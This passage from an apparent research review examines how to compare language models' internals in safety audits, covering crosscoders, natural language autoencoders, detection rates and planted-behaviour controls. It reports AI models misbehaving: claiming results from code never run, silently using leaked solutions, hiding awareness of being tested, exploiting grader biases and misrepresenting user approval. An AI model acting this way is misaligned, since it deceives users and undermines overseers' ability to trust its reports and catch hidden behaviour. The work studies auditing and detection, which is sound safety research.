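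Their main method makes the opposite assumption to the DFC's. It uses one dictionary of 32,768 features for four models from different families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The models' encoders together determine which 128 features are active, except in half of the training steps, when one randomly chosen model's encoder determines them alone. The loss also rewards features from one model that can reconstruct the others' activations. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs, and the median correlation between models rose to 0.79.

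The training rewards sharing, so the method itself produces part of that agreement. In an earlier set-up, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the reward for reconstructing other models was removed. Crosscoders that reserve capacity for differences also fit their models well, so a good fit is weak evidence of how different the models are.

The same experiment shows that a feature can easily look specific to one model in a small sample. Ognev and colleagues called a feature specific if only one model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the features that were specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% were still specific with 100,000 tokens. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and 42% had become too rare to count. By contrast, 92% of the features that all four models used in the smaller sample were still used by all four in the larger one.

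High sharing scores also need a baseline. By one measure, an average of 3.88 out of four models used each feature, only slightly more than the 3.65 found when features of similar frequency were randomly reassigned. The correlations and the choice of features for each token were much further above chance.

Explained variance can also miss differences that matter for safety. Ognev and colleagues trained a new encoder and decoder to connect Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a dictionary built from base models, leaving the dictionary unchanged. The dictionary explained as much of the variance in the model's activations as the model's own SAE did. Either instruction tuning added little that needed new features, or its effects were too small a part of the total variance to show.

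### Asking whether one interpretation fits both

Another approach, from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), is to test whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm, without matching features or first identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

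To test this, they make variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's activations are closer, after the best linear fit, to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. With n rounds and two checks per round, let s be the number of times the model's own variant is at least as close. The score is

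congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variant wins all 20 checks in ten rounds, the score is 0 and the models are easy to tell apart. If it wins ten, the score is 1, meaning that a model's own variants are no closer to it than the other model is. This suggests that the two models share an algorithm.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores between the four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43, but scores between those four and the two that count averaged only 0.01.

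They also prove bounds that connect the two kinds of similarity. If ε is the distance between two interpretations and d is the distance between the models' representations, then

ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (K + 1)

The δ terms measure how far each model's layers are from a linear relationship with its output, Δ is an upper limit on how much the models' outputs differ, and K is how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the representation. A large enough gap in representations therefore rules out a shared interpretation, but a small gap is weaker evidence because a vague interpretation can fit circuits that work quite differently.

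The test on language models was to work out who receives an object. Earlier research found that GPT-2 and Pythia solve this task with different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But the families also differ in their tokenizers, training data and other respects, any of which could affect the distances. To show that the score tracks the algorithm, researchers would need two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one. A few GPT-2 and Pythia models matched more closely than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

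This method could help a developer decide whether an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. It is less useful for finding hidden behaviour, because it needs a chosen task and a way to tell which components matter for that task. To compare GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. Like CKA, congruity is symmetric, so it cannot show which model is easier to interpret.

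### What would settle whether it works

Researchers could start by running the DFC on two training runs of one model, such as Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. They should check every exclusive feature as they would for an unrelated pair and count those that pass. If two Pythia runs produced nearly as many confirmed features as Pythia and an unrelated model of similar size, the checks would be too weak to support claims about differences.

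Researchers should also vary the size of the exclusive groups, for example from 0.5% to 20%. If the number of confirmed features kept growing in proportion to group size, it would mainly reflect how large the groups were. If it levelled off at a similar number across different seeds, that number would be a reasonable estimate of how many differences the method can detect.

Researchers could use the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* to test whether the DFC can find a known difference between unrelated models. They could compare an OLMo model trained to mention submarines with an ordinary Gemma model, then compare the same Gemma model with an ordinary OLMo model. A submarine feature that appeared only in the first comparison, across several seeds, would show that the DFC can find a planted difference between architectures. The versions with the quirk built into post-training would be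 the most informative, since existing tools perform poorly on them even when the ancestor is available.

Finally, an agent that can only question the two models should attempt the same task. If it found the planted behaviours as often as an agent with the DFC's features did, auditors would have little reason to train a crosscoder for an unrelated pair. If the DFC revealed behaviours that questioning missed, it would be worth using despite its many false positives, as long as auditors tested each feature before relying on it.

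## What a safety conclusion from such a comparison requires

Auditors who confirm a difference between two models still have to work out what it means for safety. A developer might want to conclude that a new model hides less than an old one, that a model is safe because tools found nothing in it, or that a training method makes models more transparent. Each conclusion needs its own comparison, and evidence for one may not support another.

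### Whether a new model hides less than an old one

For an auditor, a model hides something when its activations contain relevant information that its reply omits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example from a coding session. An early version of the model could not run code, but it wrote that one of its two game strategies won "decisively" in its test runs. A tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

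The tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a short text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry much of what the activation contains. The text can still include false details, and its claims about general themes are more often true than its specific claims.

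To compare how much two models hide, researchers would run both on the same prompts and count the transcripts that the tool flags. These counts also depend on the tool. Suppose it detects a share d of the transcripts with hidden content and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. If t is the true share with hidden content, the share it flags is

r = t·d + (1 − t)·f, which gives t = (r − f) / (d − f)

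With invented figures, the correction can reverse the result:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged (r) | 20% | 14% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 35% |
| False alarms (f) | 4% | 4% |
| Estimated true share (t) | 29% | 32% |

The new model produces fewer flags but probably hides slightly more. Its tokenizer, depth or distillation could lower d, as could a poorly trained tool, so researchers have to measure d and f in each model before comparing flags.

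The models must also have had equal opportunities to hide something. Anthropic ran a behavioural test, using coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, to see whether a model that used a leaked solution would tell the user. It calculated the rate of silent use across all tasks and again for only the tasks where the model had found the solution. Without the second figure, a model that is bad at finding leaks would look more honest. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Three other Claude models had lower rates, but the samples were too small for the differences to be significant.

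### Whether finding nothing means a model is safe

To support the claim that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour, researchers need to compare it with copies of the same model that have a dangerous behaviour planted in them, rather than with an older model. The auditors need to examine each version without knowing which one it is. Finding nothing in the original is reassuring only if they usually find the planted behaviour in the copies.

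The planted behaviour must be at least as hard to find as a real one. It would be easier to find if it came from narrow fine-tuning, appeared more often than a real one, or had a trigger that happened to be in the auditors' prompts.

As with the distilled students, a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the tool detects few hidden behaviours. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from a prior of 10% to 6.2% if the tool detects 41% of cases, and to 8.5% if it detects 16%.

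These detection rates, used here for illustration, are the activation oracles' rounded scores on the directly trained models and distilled students of Szablewski and colleagues. They are calculated over judges' verdicts, not over models.

A tool would have to detect about 91% of hidden behaviours for a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1%. Five readings at a detection rate of 41%, or fourteen at 16%, would also be enough if their errors were independent. But a tool tends to miss the same models each time, so a second tool that fails for different reasons would be more useful than a second reading with the first.

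False alarms barely affect the value of a clean result, but they make a flag much less reliable. If the tool also flags 4% of clean models, an unflagged model has a 6.4% chance of having a hidden behaviour at the higher detection rate, instead of 6.2%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them with a hidden behaviour, the tool would flag 41 of those 100 and 36 of the 900 clean models, so only 53% of the flagged models would have a hidden behaviour. At the lower detection rate, only 31% would.

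The same calculation applies when two models both produce a clean result. If the tool's detection rate is 41% for the old model and 16% for the new one, the new model is more likely to contain something the tool missed.

### Whether a training method makes models more transparent

To support a claim about a training method, researchers need to train several models with each method, starting from the same base model and using the same data where the methods allow. The models should be about equally capable and show any behaviour being studied equally often. If only one method teaches a chat template, researchers also need to test both kinds of model with and without the template.

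The number of models matters more than the number of features scored in each. Suppose the scores of models trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 0.04. With three models per method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.033, so the difference would have to reach about 0.09 to be significant. Scoring 10,000 features per model instead of 100 would not help, because it reduces only the error within each model.

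A training method may also improve the score without making the model more open. If training rewards sparse activations, for instance, a tool that assumes sparsity will work better on the resulting model. Researchers should therefore include at least one test that the method was not designed to improve, such as whether auditors find a planted behaviour more often.

### Controls and the errors they prevent

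Researchers should give both models the same prompts, use the same graders and read the same number of tokens per reply, so that a difference in measurement isn't mistaken for a difference between the models. If a tool wrongly flags one token in 1,000 and its errors are independent, reading 50 tokens per transcript gives a false alarm in 5% of transcripts, and reading 500 gives a false alarm in 39%. If researchers read every token, a model that writes longer replies would therefore seem to hide more. But a fixed sample can miss a brief remark in a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem with a test in which a model has a chance to blackmail an engineer. When they read 50 tokens per transcript, their NLA measured less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written down.

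Even a shared training recipe may not be enough for a safety conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using the same text and the same relative depth in each model. The Opus NLA reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two but did best on four of five tests of what can be learned from the explanations. The three NLAs had different training budgets and settings, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

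Choosing layers in advance prevents researchers from searching one model harder than another, or from reporting whichever layer supports their conclusion. The choice of layer can also affect what a tool finds. In a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motive, an NLA just before the middle layer produced terms related to that motive. NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although they often mentioned individual habits that came from it. The researchers knew where to look because earlier work had found a related feature near the middle. An auditor of a new model could choose layers by testing the tool on copies with planted behaviours, then use the same layers in the real audit.

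Repeating the comparison with different random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. A claim about two particular models requires running the tool with several seeds, and a claim about a training method also requires several training runs.

A null comparison measures what the tool reports when the difference of interest is absent. The best null uses a second model trained the same way except for the part under study. Without this comparison, researchers may mistake ordinary effects of training for a discovery. Those effects can be large. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that many features changed a lot on random chat questions between an early and a final version of the model, but most of them represented the formatting of the conversation.

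Researchers can check whether the tool works equally well on both models by planting a known behaviour in each at equal strength. Without this control, they could conclude that a model is clean when the tool simply reads it poorly. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that, as a minimum standard, every benchmark report how often its models show the planted behaviour. The control requires many planted behaviours. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 41% from one of 16%, researchers would need about 50 per model. *AuditBench*, by comparison, has 56 planted models in total.

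A causal test checks whether the model uses what the tool found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random direction had a smaller effect. Both models in a comparison would need this test, with random directions of matched strength in each.

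### The case for comparing behaviour instead

Comparing only what two models write avoids many of these problems. It works even if the models have different tokenizers, layers or architectures, or their weights are private.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), compares two methods of finding differences between two models. The models answered the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar differences and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as that one model gives more dangerous advice. The other method found differences with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A second language model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting, but the SAE's were more often about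 details such as punctuation.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The hypothesis about harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%).

This is good evidence for trying the simpler method first, but it doesn't show that examining internals adds nothing. The SAE method ran both models' answers through a separate "reader" model, so neither method used the internals of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues think that access to those internals could plausibly have exposed the planted assumption about the user's gender, which both methods missed.

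Rare behaviours are another problem. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 1,000 answers. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an output-based method that makes rare differences more common. It exaggerates the gap between two models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

With α = 1, the amplified model's output identified some scenarios as tests when Sonnet 4.5's had not, and identified others earlier than Sonnet 4.5's did. The method requires access to token scores and two models that share a vocabulary. It can reveal a rare behaviour only if that behaviour affects the scores on the prompts researchers try.

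Internals may be more useful for explaining a behaviour than for discovering it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the Haiku 3.5 model, which behaves oddly because it exploits supposed biases in the AI systems that grade it. With an NLA, the agent could find this explanation without seeing training data. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found, and SAEs did not reliably help. An agent that could search the pretraining text, which included documents about the biases, did well without an NLA. The researchers had also changed the rules for grading the investigations to credit evidence from internals. This was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the NLA.

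The best reason to compare models' internals is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well because of it. Behavioural comparisons would then show how two models act during tests, which may differ from how they act in use.

### White-box comparisons in system cards

Anthropic studied this problem before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it was being tested. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, and checked that it also worked on other versions. They then compared an early version with the final one. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most. In one set of tests, they measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

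They then ran a causal test on 100 scenarios in which the final model never misbehaved without steering. They steered it against 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. Steering against any of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and steering against some of them also caused misbehaviour, at rates of up to 8–9%. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour.

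This study includes several of the controls. The versions share an ancestor and a tool, and the random features rule out the possibility that any strong disturbance causes misbehaviour. However, the researchers adjusted the steering strength as they went along and used only one layer of one training run. The tempting scenarios also closely resembled ones used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that style.

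The card's comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, and Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4.5 did no worse even when steered. With 100 scenarios each, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance. The comparison may also be unfair to Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers steered only that model. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it recognised a test, the same steering would have raised its rate too.

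Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed, but acknowledged that this does not rule out deception. Testing the method on copies of the model with planted deception would have shown how likely it was to find such features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the NLA's explanation of any sampled token indicated awareness. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

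The researchers used 50 transcripts of real coding work as a null, and the NLA flagged two. They take this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with 6% of transcripts flagged is therefore not clearly above the noise floor. Two other checks are more convincing. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. These checks support comparisons between conditions within Opus 4.6, but not between Opus 4.6 and another model.

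Later cards do make claims across models, with less support. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, showed significant awareness of evaluations that it did not always express. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did. It added a finding about Sonnet 5 alone, that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use.

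The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a broader search, in which an AI investigator used an NLA to look for places where the model's internals differed from what it wrote. The investigator found ten kinds of behaviour, including leaving out a caveat that the model internally treated as important and representing the user as having approved an action when they had not. Anthropic calls these findings "consistent with what has been observed in prior models" and does not consider any of them a sign of serious misalignment.

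The card gives no rates for earlier models, so readers can't check that comparison. The investigator mostly read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic describes neither a noise floor nor a causal test for these findings. The same card's behavioural audit is much better controlled. It used the same set of roughly 2,100 starting instructions for each model, ran about 4,100 investigations per model, and reported confidence intervals. The NLA search is useful for suggesting what to investigate, but it cannot show whether Mythos 5.1 hides more or less than its predecessors.

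A safety conclusion also needs a text-only baseline. In the coding session, anyone who knew that the model could not run code could tell that the test results were invented. Giving the same investigator the transcripts without the NLA would show how many findings depend on the activations.

In a controlled version, researchers would run the old and new models on the same prompts, half from evaluations and half from real use. In some of the prompts, they could tell the model that it is being tested and ask it not to mention this. They would then know that the information was present but unspoken, and could estimate the detection rate in each model without training any copies. An instruction probably leaves a clearer trace than a suspicion the model forms by itself, so the estimate would be too high.

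### Applying a finding to the next model

Developers release new models every few months and would like to reuse what they learned from the last one. Trott proposes five ways a finding might carry over. Suppose a component in one model detects fictional scenarios. Another model might have a component that does the same job (functional), sits at a similar depth (positional), appears at a similar point in training (developmental), interacts with other components in the same way (relational) or occupies a similar region of the weights or activations (configurational). A finding can carry over in some of these ways but not others.

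Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on attention heads that look at the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. Timing was very consistent. The heads usually emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve based on training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. Position was less consistent than timing between seeds, and especially between sizes.

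Attending to the previous token is a simple operation that nearly every language model needs, and all the Pythia models learned from the same data. A feature for recognising tests depends much more on post-training, so it may well transfer less reliably between models. Even for the simpler operation, the best layer in one model did not reliably predict the best layer in another.

A developer who has found such a feature in one model can reasonably look for one with the same function in the next, but needs to measure the layer, steering strength and detection rate again. Szablewski and colleagues give similar advice about tools, because switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods made a planted behaviour easiest to find.
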